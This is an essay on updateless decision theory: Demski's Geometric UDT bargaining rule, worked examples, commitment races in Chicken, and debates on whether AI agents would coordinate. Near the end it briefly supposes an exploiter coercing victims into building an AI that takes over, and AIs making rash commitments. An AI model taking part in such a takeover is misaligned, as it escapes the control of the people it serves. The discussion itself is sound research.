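People who bargain usually have a *fallback policy*, which they follow if the talks fail. Negotiators call it the BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The *Nash bargaining solution* picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Suppose one agreement gains each of two parties 5, while another gains one of them 9 and the other 1. Both total 10, but the products are 25 and 9, so the solution favours the even split. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* says that ranking agreements by this product gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean of the gains, which for two parties is the square root of the product.

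In Geometric UDT the parties are hypotheses, so nobody actually negotiates. The agent splits its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and works out what each policy would be worth if each hypothesis were true. It then chooses the policy σ that maximises

Πᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, σ) − E(u | Hᵢ, b)]

Π is the product of the terms for all the hypotheses. E(u | Hᵢ, σ) is the utility the agent expects from σ if Hᵢ is true, and *b* is the fallback. Demski's fallback is whatever an updateful agent would do, so a hypothesis has more influence on the fallback as evidence for it builds up. If the bargain leaves no hypothesis worse off than the fallback, the agent can expect to do at least as well as an updateful agent, whichever hypothesis is true.

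The formula doesn't guarantee this by itself. One commenter noted that if a policy does much worse than the fallback under two hypotheses, its two losses multiply to a large positive number, and the agent will choose it. The agent must therefore consider only policies that do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis. The commenter thought the problem was easy to rule out by assumption, but without this restriction the rule would fail in Demski's example.

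### Puppies and rainbows

Suppose the designers of a superintelligent AI think that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and that each is equally likely. The AI will find out which is true within three seconds of starting up.

Demski begins with a case where people care only about their own world. Filling rainbow-world with rainbows is worth 100, and filling puppy-world with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. Anything else is worth nothing. The ex ante value is 45 for always making puppies, 50 for always making rainbows, and 95 for making whatever people turn out to value. A UDT agent therefore chooses to learn what people value, as an updateful agent would.

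The result changes if people also care about what the AI does in the other world. Diffractor named such values "nosy neighbors". A utility function that scores a world only on the facts in that world can still express them, because those facts can include facts about other worlds. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and a person who cares about puppies might care whether the simulation contains any. Demski adds that if mathematical statements are true or false, then mathematics already includes descriptions of both worlds, or good approximations to them. A powerful being could also create or destroy real puppies depending on what it predicts the AI would have done in rainbow-world, and then even people who care only about their own world would have a reason to care about the other.

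Suppose people care about both worlds equally, whichever values they have. The AI's four policies are then worth the following:

| What the AI makes | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppies in both worlds | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Rainbows in both worlds | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Puppies in puppy-world, rainbows in rainbow-world | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Rainbows in puppy-world, puppies in rainbow-world | 90 | 100 | 95 |

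An AI using UDT always makes rainbows, even if it sees at once that people love puppies, because its prior gives slightly more weight to rainbows. The designers could give nosy values a probability of zero, but Demski rejects this because human values may well be nosy.

Under Geometric UDT, the fallback is to make what people value in each world, which is worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis and 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. The rule excludes always making rainbows because that would lower the value under the puppy hypothesis to 0. No policy can raise one value without lowering the other, so the fallback is already on the *Pareto frontier*. Bargaining therefore leaves it unchanged, and the AI makes puppies for people who love puppies.

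This result depends on the restriction. If the AI made nothing, it would lose 90 under one hypothesis and 100 under the other. The product of these losses is 9,000, while the fallback scores 0, so the unrestricted formula would favour making nothing. Even under the restricted formula, the fallback ties with the last policy in the table, which gives people in each world what they don't value, so the AI also has to break ties in favour of the fallback.

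### A case with something to trade

Bargaining can do more when each world is better suited to what people in the other world value. Suppose puppies are worth 40 in puppy-world and 80 in rainbow-world, while rainbows are worth 200 in puppy-world and 100 in rainbow-world. As before, people care about both worlds.

| Policy | Puppy hypothesis | Rainbow hypothesis | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
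| Make what people value in each world (updateful) | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Always make rainbows (UDT) | 0 | 300 | 150 |
| Always make puppies | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| Make puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world (Geometric UDT) | 80 | 200 | 140 |

The last policy gains 40 under one hypothesis and 100 under the other, so the product of its gains is 4,000. Dividing a world between puppies and rainbows doesn't give a larger product. The agent expects twice as much as an updateful agent under either hypothesis, and its ex ante value is only 10 below UDT's.

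But in puppy-world the AI now surrounds puppy-loving people with rainbows. They are better off only if they care as much as the example supposes about puppies in a world that turned out not to exist. Anyone who thinks paying in counterfactual mugging is absurd will probably object to this too.

Demski notes that a policy on the Pareto frontier also maximises expected utility under some prior. In this example, an ordinary UDT agent would choose the last policy if it gave the puppy hypothesis any probability between 5/9 and 5/6. A Geometric UDT agent therefore behaves like an updateless agent with different odds. Demski calls the agent's original odds its honest prior, and the odds that fit its behaviour a fair prior. The honest prior can lead the agent to sacrifice the true hypothesis completely, even when the evidence for it is overwhelming, whereas the fair prior can't.

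### Taking probabilities into account

The basic formula weights all hypotheses equally, and their probabilities affect the result only through the fallback. Suppose the designers split the rainbow hypothesis into three identical ones, perhaps according to why people like rainbows. They have learned nothing new, but the gain from making rainbows now appears three times in the product. The AI would make puppies in only seven-eighths of rainbow-world and rainbows everywhere else, so the values would be 70 and 212.5 instead of 80 and 200.

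Demski therefore suggests another version that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability:

Πᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, σ) − E(u | Hᵢ, b)]^P(Hᵢ)

The three rainbow hypotheses now have a probability of 1/6 each, and their powers add up to the original 1/2, so the values return to 80 and 200. An unlikely hypothesis has less influence but still gets at least as much value as it would from updateful choice. If the designers gave puppies a probability of 1 per cent, the AI would make puppies in just over half of rainbow-world and rainbows everywhere else. The values would be about 41 and 249, which leaves the puppy hypothesis slightly above the 40 it gets from updateful choice.

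Measuring a hypothesis's gains in smaller or larger units doesn't change which policy scores highest, because it multiplies every policy's score by the same amount. This answers one commenter's worry that improbable hypotheses would get too much weight when gains are smaller than 1. The commenter reasoned that raising such a number to a small power makes it larger.

Demski expects all of this to apply to uncertainty about the correct prior as well as uncertainty about values. The designers can treat people's true values as one more fact about the world, and UDT already treats probabilities partly as a measure of how much the agent cares about each possibility. If the designers had narrowed the correct prior to two candidates, as in Demski's earlier example, the rule would prevent the AI from sacrificing everything that matters under the correct prior.

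### When one side can only lose

Demski's 2024 sketch applied bargaining to the stranger who keeps asking for $100 on the strength of a single coin toss. Suppose he will come five times, with the same $10,000 reward on tails each time, and the agent starts with $500. UDT pays all five times. Demski instead maximises the product of the agent's final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails, with a fallback of $0 on both:

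Pay once: $400 × $10,500 = 4.2 million

Pay twice: $300 × $20,500 = 6.15 million

Pay three times: $200 × $30,500 = 6.1 million

The agent pays twice and then stops. This kind of bargain can depend on the size of the stakes in a way that UDT's calculation doesn't.

This result depends on the fallback of $0. An updateful agent refuses every time and keeps its $500 however the coin lands. If that is the fallback instead, any payment is a loss on heads that money on tails can't make up for. Demski had already noticed in 2024 that the branch that benefits from the mugging has nothing to offer the branch that pays, so neither has a reason to bargain. Under Geometric UDT, an agent that treats heads and tails as separate hypotheses therefore never pays in a simple counterfactual mugging. Demski could only vaguely imagine the agent sometimes paying as part of a larger bargain that covers other decisions.

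Chicken has the same structure. Demski doesn't apply the rule to it, but we can work out its recommendation from Alice's payoffs. Suppose she treats "this predictor is responsive" and "this predictor is stubborn" as separate hypotheses. An updateful Alice yields to anyone who dares, so yielding is her fallback.

| Alice's policy | Responsive predictor | Stubborn predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Yield if he dares (fallback) | −1 | −1 |
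| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Dare with probability 0.11 if he dares | 0 | −1.99 |

The last row again assumes that the responsive predictor fears a crash as much as Alice does and can't foresee the random draw. If she dares with probability *q* after seeing him dare, she expects −1 − 9*q* against a stubborn predictor. Any chance of daring makes her worse off under that hypothesis, so the rule forbids it and she always yields. A responsive predictor foresees this and dares, so she gets −1 every time.

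The probability of the stubborn hypothesis makes no difference. Even if Alice thought only one driver in a million was stubborn, so that UDT valued always daring at −0.00001, she would still yield. The weighted version doesn't help, because raising a loss to a power doesn't turn it into a gain. Yielding would have saved her when she met Ben, who always dared. But she loses the whole advantage of being updateless in Chicken, and by her honest prior she would gain by binding herself to dare before anyone predicts what she will do.

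The same reasoning applies to Lizard World. The updateful fallback already earns the lizards' reward, so the rule forbids any policy that would forfeit that reward. Demski had hoped that bargaining would instead justify mostly ignoring Lizard World because its demands are "too greedy".

A larger bargain, of the kind Demski imagined, could change the result in Chicken. Suppose Alice thinks 5 per cent of drivers are stubborn, and before she sees the driver, a bookmaker offers her a bet that loses 0.6 if he is responsive and wins 10 if he is stubborn. An updateful Alice turns it down because she expects to lose 0.07. But if she takes the bet and always dares, she gets −0.6 against a responsive driver and 0 against a stubborn one. Both are better than −1, so the rule no longer makes her always yield. The bargain depends on the bet, or something like it, to transfer value from the responsive hypothesis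 to the stubborn one.

### How to divide the prior

Alice could have avoided the problem by dividing her prior differently. In each row of the next table, she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the driver she is about to meet is stubborn. For simplicity, she considers only two policies, always daring and yielding to drivers who dare. Yielding is worth −1 under every hypothesis.

| Alice's hypotheses | Value of always daring under each | What she does |
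|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of drivers are stubborn | −0.5 | Dares |
| 2 per cent or 8 per cent are stubborn (equally likely) | −0.2 or −0.8 | Dares |
| None are stubborn (90 per cent likely) or half are (10 per cent likely) | 0 or −5 | Yields |
| This driver is responsive (95 per cent likely) or stubborn (5 per cent likely) | 0 or −10 | Yields |

With a single hypothesis, the rule is the same as UDT, since the agent maximises its expected gain over the fallback. In the mugging, for example, an agent whose only hypothesis is that the coin is fair and the stranger is honest averages over heads and tails and pays. If the agent instead has a separate hypothesis for every possible state of the world, it can never take a risk that an updateful agent would have avoided, unless something in the same world makes up for the loss.

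In *Geometric UDT*, an agent averages over possibilities within a hypothesis, as an updateless agent does, but protects each hypothesis from being sacrificed to the others, so its decisions can depend on how the prior is divided. Raising gains to the power of their probabilities reduces this effect, as it did with the three rainbow hypotheses, but doesn't remove it when a division separates the cases where a policy gains from those where it loses. *Geometric UDT* gives no rule for grouping possibilities into hypotheses, which leaves designers a choice much like Soto's choice of which facts to ignore.

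The bargain also includes only hypotheses that the agent has thought of. Suppose Alice has never imagined stubborn drivers. She has no hypothesis under which daring loses, so the rule lets her dare. When she does think of them, she has to bargain again, and the result depends on how she describes the new possibility. If she adds stubborn drivers as a separate hypothesis, she yields to everyone who dares, but if she adjusts her estimate of how many drivers are stubborn, she yields only when the new estimate is above 10 per cent. A responsive driver who can make her think of stubborn drivers as a separate hypothesis can therefore exploit her, even if she decides that stubborn drivers are extremely rare.

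### Hypotheses that want opposite things

A hypothesis that can't gain causes trouble even when the proposed policy loses nothing under it. Suppose Alice can do the research described earlier, and treats its two possible findings as separate hypotheses. Compared with the fallback, acting on the findings gains 1 if no drivers are stubborn and loses nothing if half are. This policy is clearly an improvement, but its score is 1 × 0 = 0, the same as the fallback's, so the formula alone gives her no reason to prefer it.

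Demski discusses a more serious case, in which the utility function under one hypothesis is the negative of the utility function under another. Any gain for one is then an equal loss for the other, so any policy that harms neither gives both a gain of zero. This makes the product of all the hypotheses' gains zero too, so the formula scores the policy the same as the fallback, even if it would greatly benefit every other hypothesis. When a commenter asked whether one conflicting pair really ruins the whole bargain, Demski could see no way around it.

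A tie-breaking rule could preserve some of these improvements by ignoring hypotheses that can't gain, as long as the chosen policy doesn't harm them. It wouldn't help if the policy itself were good under one hypothesis in the pair and bad under the other. In the example with something to trade, suppose the AI adds a hypothesis that people hate rainbows exactly as much as they love them under the rainbow hypothesis. Making puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world gains 100 under the rainbow hypothesis, so it loses 100 under the new one. The rule therefore forbids it, even if the new hypothesis is extremely unlikely.

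If the AI considers such a broad range of values that every utility function has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the fallback, and Geometric UDT becomes ordinary updateful choice. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning. One possible solution is to require Pareto-optimality only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it almost certainly includes true human values. The designers would then have to decide which hypotheses the AI may sacrifice. If they left out the true one, it would lose the protection that bargaining was meant to provide.

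### Might it be right to always make rainbows?

In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, a reader argued that UDT had given the right answer in the original example. The reader reasoned that if people care equally about both worlds whichever values they have, there is no point in finding out which world they live in. The AI should then make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make.

Demski replied that this depends on what the even odds represent. If people really care half about puppies and half about rainbows, the AI should make rainbows. But if they have one true value and don't know which it is, an AI that maximises that value would be best for them. The reader answered that this distinction disappears if people are supposed to care about both worlds, because someone who would happily impose their true value on every world, whatever that value turned out to be, doesn't expect to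 gain anything from an AI that finds out which value it is.

Demski compared the argument for Geometric UDT to frequentist statistics, which looks for methods with guarantees that hold whatever the true state of the world. On this view, people can know that Geometric UDT is better according to their true values without knowing what those values are. This is true when the alternative is updateful choice, because Geometric UDT never does worse than its fallback, but not when the alternative is UDT. For example, when people value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 and Geometric UDT gets only 100. Nobody can know in advance that the bargain will serve them better than UDT, so this guarantee doesn't answer the reader's objection.

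Demski also mentioned a different defence, without relying on it. People might be unable to assign definite probabilities to their possible values, and might then judge each policy by its worst case. Making what people value in each world is worth at least 90, while always making rainbows could be worth nothing. This reasoning would support the bargain in the example, but anyone who accepts it gives up the even odds that UDT's answer depends on. In a draft posted with the reply, Demski seemed to come to agree with the reader that the benefit of an AI learning people's values depends on those values not being nosy.

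Another reader thought people object to the rainbows for a different reason: they want the AI to follow a good process for working out what they value. This reader suggested telling the AI to match its actions to the values it observes, instead of trying to satisfy those values across all the worlds it might have been in. UDT would then choose to learn, as it did when people cared only about their own world. But the AI would ignore anything people do care about in other worlds, and Demski had introduced the bargain partly to avoid assuming that they care about nothing there.

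## Will updateless agents coordinate with one another?

The hypotheses in Geometric UDT all belong to one agent, which can settle the bargain between them by itself. Alice and Ben are separate agents, and they crashed because each fixed a policy while expecting the other to adapt to it. Writers on updateless decision theory disagree about whether more capable agents would avoid such crashes.

### Would capable agents find a way?

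Yudkowsky expects updateless agents to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no party could do better without another doing worse. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, he said that commitment races happen only between agents who would "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed.

His confidence goes back to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Standard game theory predicts that two rational players who meet only once will both defect. Yudkowsky doubted that two perfectly rational players who understood each other would have to accept this outcome, and he developed timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, while looking for something better. He recommends the same doubt about any argument that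 the first player to commit must get $9 out of $10, leaving the other with $1.

Soto doubts that greater ability would be enough, because agents who get better at cooperating may also get better at taking a little more than their share. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he grants that very capable agents of similar ability would coordinate easily if their skill at cooperating grew much faster than their skill at trickery, but he calls this an additional assumption. He thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that most superintelligences will reach Pareto-optimal agreements easily and from the start.

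Dai is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and says that others who worked on it got stuck at roughly the same place. Dai's list of unsolved puzzles, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, includes this problem. Dai suggests that agents may be able to do no better than try to win the races as cleverly as they can, with some trade and cooperation mixed in.

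Yudkowsky replied that he also saw a basic structural problem that he didn't know how to resolve. He had been describing properties a solution would need, and did not claim to have derived one. He and Dai therefore disagree mostly about how likely someone is to find a solution.

Kokotajlo's later view falls between theirs. He expects agents who deserve to be called rational to handle commitment races well, but he isn't confident that the AIs people build will be like that. Someone might give an AI one of the standard decision theories, or a young AI might pick one up from its surroundings and get caught in a race before it can improve itself. He also suspects that no simple theory, UDT included, does well among many different agents who keep learning about one another and making commitments. Most people might do better than the best such theory. He would rather start by imagining a wise person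 with excellent tools and then look for flaws in how that person would decide.

Among other practical steps, he suggests that an agent keep thinking about most things but put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it understands bargaining better. On balance he expects AIs to get along better than people do, though he called the problem one of his top priorities.

### A rule for unfair offers

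Yudkowsky illustrated his position with a way of responding to unfair demands. Two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise they get nothing. The proposer demands $6, and the responder thinks $5 each would be fair. The responder agrees with probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than

5/6 × $6 = $5

He would have done at least as well by asking for $5. For any demand *d* above a fair share *f*, the responder agrees with probability just under *f*/*d*. Ignoring the "just under", the results are:

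| Demand | Chance of agreement | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $6 | 5/6 | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $8 | 5/8 | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 5/9 | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The proposer can't escape this by committing to his demand earlier, because the responder's answer depends on the size of the demand, not its timing. The responder refuses just often enough to make the demand unprofitable, without trying to hurt the proposer any further. Alice's 11 per cent chance of daring similarly made it unprofitable for a responsive driver to dare.

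A proposer who sincerely thinks that $6 is his fair share will go on demanding it. The two of them then lose a sixth of the money on average, but they don't end up at war. The responder pays for this, since he would have got $4 by agreeing every time and now expects $3.33. Suppose a proportion *s* of proposers will demand $6 whatever he does, while the rest will demand $6 only from someone who always agrees to it. Yudkowsky's rule is worth

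(1 − s) × $5 + s × $3.33 = $5 − $1.67s

This is better than $4 if *s* is below 60 per cent. So the responder still has to estimate how many people will adapt to his policy, as Alice did with stubborn drivers, but he loses far less than she does if he is wrong.

One participant in the discussion argued that other agents may have adopted their own rule against compromise, for the same reason the responder adopted his, and may refuse to reconsider it for fear of losing bargaining power. Such agents aren't obviously stupid, because their commitment looked good ex ante. Kokotajlo answered that they wouldn't be exploiting the responder, since exploiters gain from what they do. But he agreed that they could make the responder very unhappy, and that if there were enough of them, resisting them might not be worth it.

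Responders who give in too easily cause a different problem. If half of all responders always accept a demand for $6 and the proposer can't tell them apart, the others have to accept with probability below 2/3 to make the demand unprofitable. Once five-sixths always accept, the rest can't deter the demand even by always refusing. Yudkowsky made the general point years earlier that the penalty for an unfair demand must be steep enough to outweigh what the proposer can gain from the few who give in.

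### What counts as fair?

He made that remark under *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, where he first set out the idea. The post uses four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma between players who can read each other's code. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, the players total (12, 12) if they always cooperate and (8, 8) if they always defect.

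Suppose the second player will cooperate in only three rounds, provided the first cooperates in all four. The result is (9, 14), which is Pareto-optimal and gives the first player more than 8. But if he accepts, everyone who reads his code will offer him only this. Yudkowsky's principle is that he should accept less than his fair share of 12 only if the second player also gets less than 12.

This lets players reach an agreement even when they sincerely disagree about what is fair. If the second player thinks (11, 13) is fair, the two players can settle on (10, 11). Each gets less than under either idea of fairness, so neither profits from holding an unusual one. Yudkowsky imagines each player preparing a list of increasingly unfair outcomes, each worse for the opponent than the one before, and the two meeting somewhere in the middle.

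Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the *other* considers that player's fair share. This gives (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). But a player's idea of fairness then affects only the opponent's result, so a player loses nothing by threatening the opponent with a harsher one. One commenter showed that players using Yudkowsky's lists would both gain by shrinking the penalties until they were just short of Armstrong's outcome. Another thought that even a tiny penalty was worth keeping, because without it a player has no reason to treat the other well.

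All of this assumes that each player already knows what is fair. Yudkowsky calls the fair point "magical" and leaves open how to find it. An even split of $10 is easy to work out, but different players' utilities have no common unit. Multiplying all of one player's utilities by ten doesn't change her choices, but it changes which division looks equal. The responder must also know what the proposer can do after a refusal. A buyer who can make the same unfair offer next door loses little when one seller refuses.

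*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises the idea to any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The players have these sets from the start, so two agents who use different formulas for fairness, like those in Kokotajlo's war, still have different sets. Yudkowsky's principle might let them settle for an outcome slightly worse than either wanted, if their ideas of fairness aren't too far apart.

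Dai objected that Yudkowsky had only said what he would do in one particular game. Dai didn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even one as informal as the original description of UDT 1.1. The rule requires one player to make a demand and the other to answer it, but when Alice and Ben choose at the same moment, both are making demands.

### What a theory of several updateless agents would need

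Under UDT, a single agent chooses the policy that is best by its own prior. To use the formula against Ben, Alice needs a probability for each outcome given each of her policies, so she has to estimate how his policy depends on hers. The earlier examples specified this dependence. In the copying game, the copies ran the same code, and in Chicken, the responsive predictor played the best reply to whatever she chose.

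Ben chooses his policy in the same way, using his own estimate of how her policy depends on his. UDT doesn't specify what either estimate should be or ensure that the two agree. If each player is confident that the other will adapt, they crash, even though both have followed UDT perfectly.

Standard game theory partly answers this with the *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Chicken has one equilibrium in which Alice dares and Ben swerves, and another in which they do the reverse. The concept doesn't determine which one they will reach, and if Alice expects the first while Ben expects the second, both dare. One commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* tried to resolve this and concluded that neither daring nor swerving could be right against a driver who always dares.

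In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni tries to explain step by step why very capable bargainers might still make incompatible demands. Suppose Alice and Ben each submit a program to bargain for them, and can prove to each other what their programs will do. Ben could read Alice's program before choosing his own. But her program may demand more from anyone who read it first, because someone who reads it is probably prepared to adapt to it. So Ben may get a worse deal if he reads her program, but he risks making an incompatible demand if he doesn't.

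He could instead choose without looking, and have his program lower its demands whenever they conflict with Alice's. But she has an incentive to add a clause that demands more from such programs too.

They might also hope to coordinate because they reason alike. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can follow the same decision theory and still model the problem differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Studying Ben's past behaviour wouldn't necessarily tell Alice what he will do now, either. He probably had less at stake then, and he may since have changed his mind about how others bargain. Some groups of similar agents might predict one another well, but DiGiovanni doubts that all rational agents belong to a single such group.

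He concludes that researchers shouldn't assume an equilibrium, because each side has a reason not to learn what it would need to know to reach one, but he doesn't claim that clashes are inevitable or rational. He thinks researchers should ask what the agents would believe about each other, and why. He also distrusts "doesn't want to be exploited" as a complete explanation of an agent's behaviour. By this standard, Yudkowsky's responder needs the 60 per cent calculation as well as a sense of fairness.

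### Choosing a decision theory as a move in the game

A participant in the discussion with Soto proposed treating the choice of a decision theory as a strategic choice. If Alice picks a theory that always swerves on learning that Ben will dare, his best response is to become an agent who obviously always dares. She should therefore pick a theory under which Ben gains most by doing his part in an outcome she considers best for both of them.

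In Chicken, her program would first suggest tossing a coin to decide who dares. If Ben's program agrees, they never crash, and each gets −0.5 on average. If his program just dares, hers holds his expected payoff below −0.5 by sometimes daring too. Suppose he has the same payoffs as she does, and she dares with probability 0.06:

Ben: 0.06 × (−10) + 0.94 × 0 = −0.6

Alice: 0.06 × (−10) + 0.94 × (−1) = −1.54

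Ben would rather toss the coin. If he dares anyway, Alice gets less than the −1 she would get by giving way. Her policy is still better on average than giving way to everyone if fewer than about 48 per cent of drivers refuse the coin.

The participant claimed, without a formal proof, that two such programs would be in equilibrium. The programs agree on the coin only if Alice's and Ben's ideas of the best joint outcome are compatible. Suppose Ben thinks he should dare 60 per cent of the time, which would give him −0.4 and Alice −0.6. Alice's program limits him to −0.5 and his limits her to −0.6, so together they lose at least 1.1 instead of 1. To hold both of them to these limits, they would need to crash about once in 190 meetings. This matches Armstrong's result, in which each player gets what the other thinks is fair, before any extra penalty.

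Soto asked why sticking to one's own idea of fairness should persuade the other player to accept it. The other player might make a more elaborate move, such as punishing anyone whose idea of fairness is too different from his. Alice could add a rule to counter this, but whether she should depends on how common she thinks such players are. Soto still considered this kind of agreement one of the likelier ways for agents to coordinate, provided they feel safe enough thinking about each other to find it.

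### Lowering demands until they fit

In a reply to Dai's list of puzzles, Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research programme on the mathematics of learning agents, suggested a process in which agents don't need to share an idea of fairness. A researcher working under her guidance developed the process in *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024).

The process is meant to avoid a difficulty for ordinary Bayesian learners. Alice can learn to predict Ben only if her prior gives some probability to how he actually behaves. If he is as complex as she is, she generally can't represent everything he might do, and he has the same trouble with her. In *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis can describe part of what others do and leave the rest open. The agent then plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows.

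Each agent begins with a finite set of hypotheses about the others and repeats these steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis that experience has contradicted.
2. Among those left, pick one that promises the highest payoff.
3. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it.

Agents start out optimistic and gradually lower their expectations. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both start by defecting, each expecting the other to cooperate. When this fails, they try slightly less ambitious hypotheses, and they should end up cooperating if they are similar enough.

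Suppose Alice and Ben play Chicken every day, and the best they can do together is take turns swerving, so their average losses add up to at least 1. Both start out expecting to lose nothing. If they lower their expectations at the same speed, they settle at −0.5 each. If Alice lowers hers twice as fast, they settle when she expects −0.67 and he expects −0.33, so he dares on two days out of three. If Ben never lowers his, Alice eventually falls back on swerving every day, which guarantees her at least −1, and Ben loses nothing.

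*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves a result for one agent. If the agent is sufficiently patient and one of its hypotheses is true, it will in the long run get at least the payoff that hypothesis guarantees. The proof requires that the agent can always recover from a failed experiment, which excludes opponents who never forgive even one defection. It also covers only hypotheses that specify what others may do without assigning probabilities.

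What happens between updateless agents is still conjecture. The write-up predicts that two players will reach either a nearly Pareto-optimal outcome or one where one player gets only what she could have guaranteed herself against any opponent, and the other takes advantage of this. The latter is more likely when their priors are very different. With three players, two can commit to a deal that excludes the third, and the group can end up with an outcome that could be better for some players without being worse for any. In a review, Kosoy calls the argument informal, says there isn't yet even a rigorous conjecture, and considers the question very much open.

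*New paper infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory* announces a later paper from the programme, with Diffractor as first author. The later paper gives general bounds on regret, which is how much a learner loses compared with the best policy it could have followed. These bounds strengthen the part of the theory about a single learner.

Haggling also doesn't remove the incentive to be stubborn, since Ben gained by lowering his expectations more slowly. Kosoy noted that if agents can choose their speed, the choice resembles Chicken, where moving slowly is the daring option. In her sketch, agents who learn which speed works can both end up giving way quickly if each is very slow to abandon its hopes about the speed. But this takes many rounds, and a sufficiently patient agent can ignore the crashes along the way. If Alice and Ben meet only once, they can't lower their demands after a crash.

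### Would training or competition favour updateless agents?

If agents can't coordinate by reasoning, some process might still select those who coordinate well. Soto only conjectures about this and cites no experiments. He earlier compared updateless agents to gamblers who bet too much, but granted that agents who adapt might lose most of their resources to exploiters.

Both could happen in a game of Chicken. Suppose every agent starts with 20 points that it can't replenish, and drops out when they are gone. An agent that always gives way loses 1 point each time the other driver dares, so it drops out after 20 meetings if every driver it meets dares. An agent that always dares drops out after its second crash. If 5 per cent of drivers are stubborn, about 74 per cent of the daring agents remain after 20 meetings, when all the agents that give way have dropped out. If 30 per cent are stubborn,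 only about 15 per cent of the daring agents survive 10 meetings, while every agent that gives way still has half its points. Daring agents are also stubborn opponents for each other, so daring becomes worse as more of them survive.

Dai's list contains another puzzle about selection. A population consists mostly of agents who follow timeless or updateless decision theory, with a few who follow causal decision theory. They meet in random pairs for a single prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell who is who. With the payoffs from Yudkowsky's example and 10 per cent causal agents, the two groups expect:

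Updateless agents, who cooperate: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

Causal agents, who defect: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7

The updateless agents are right to cooperate, because if they all defected they would get a payoff of only 2. But the causal agents do better than they do, so if successful agents multiply, causal agents will spread until updateless agents make up only two-thirds of the population. Below that share, cooperating is worth less than 2, so the updateless agents should defect as well. If agents can recognise each other, however, the updateless agents can choose to cooperate only with one another and get 2.9, while the causal agents get 2. Competition may therefore favour being easy to identify as much as it favours any decision theory.

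Kokotajlo thinks history favours agents who resist exploitation. Few agents initially choose purely by consequences unless someone builds them that way, and evolution or culture has usually given them some defences. As more agents resist exploitation, bullies gain less. He points out that many people would pay a ransom for a relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it.

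Dai is less reassured by the human record. People give in to threats quite often, and governments negotiate with terrorists. AIs that learn from people or defer to them may be no better at resisting threats, and they will face threats unlike any that people have dealt with. An exploiter could also demand much more than a kidnapper can. For example, it could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo agrees that AIs that defer to people would be only about as good at this as those people, but he thinks AIs that learn from people might surpass them.

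Soto also finds it conceivable that selection does very little to determine which decision theory a superintelligence ends up with. Training might instil rules of thumb that develop into one theory or another, and the outcome could depend on accidents of the AI's history. Developers might then have some influence. If they saw an AI early in its development about to make a rash commitment, they could first teach it things that seem safe for any bargainer to know, such as *safe Pareto improvements*, which are agreements that leave no party worse off than its default.
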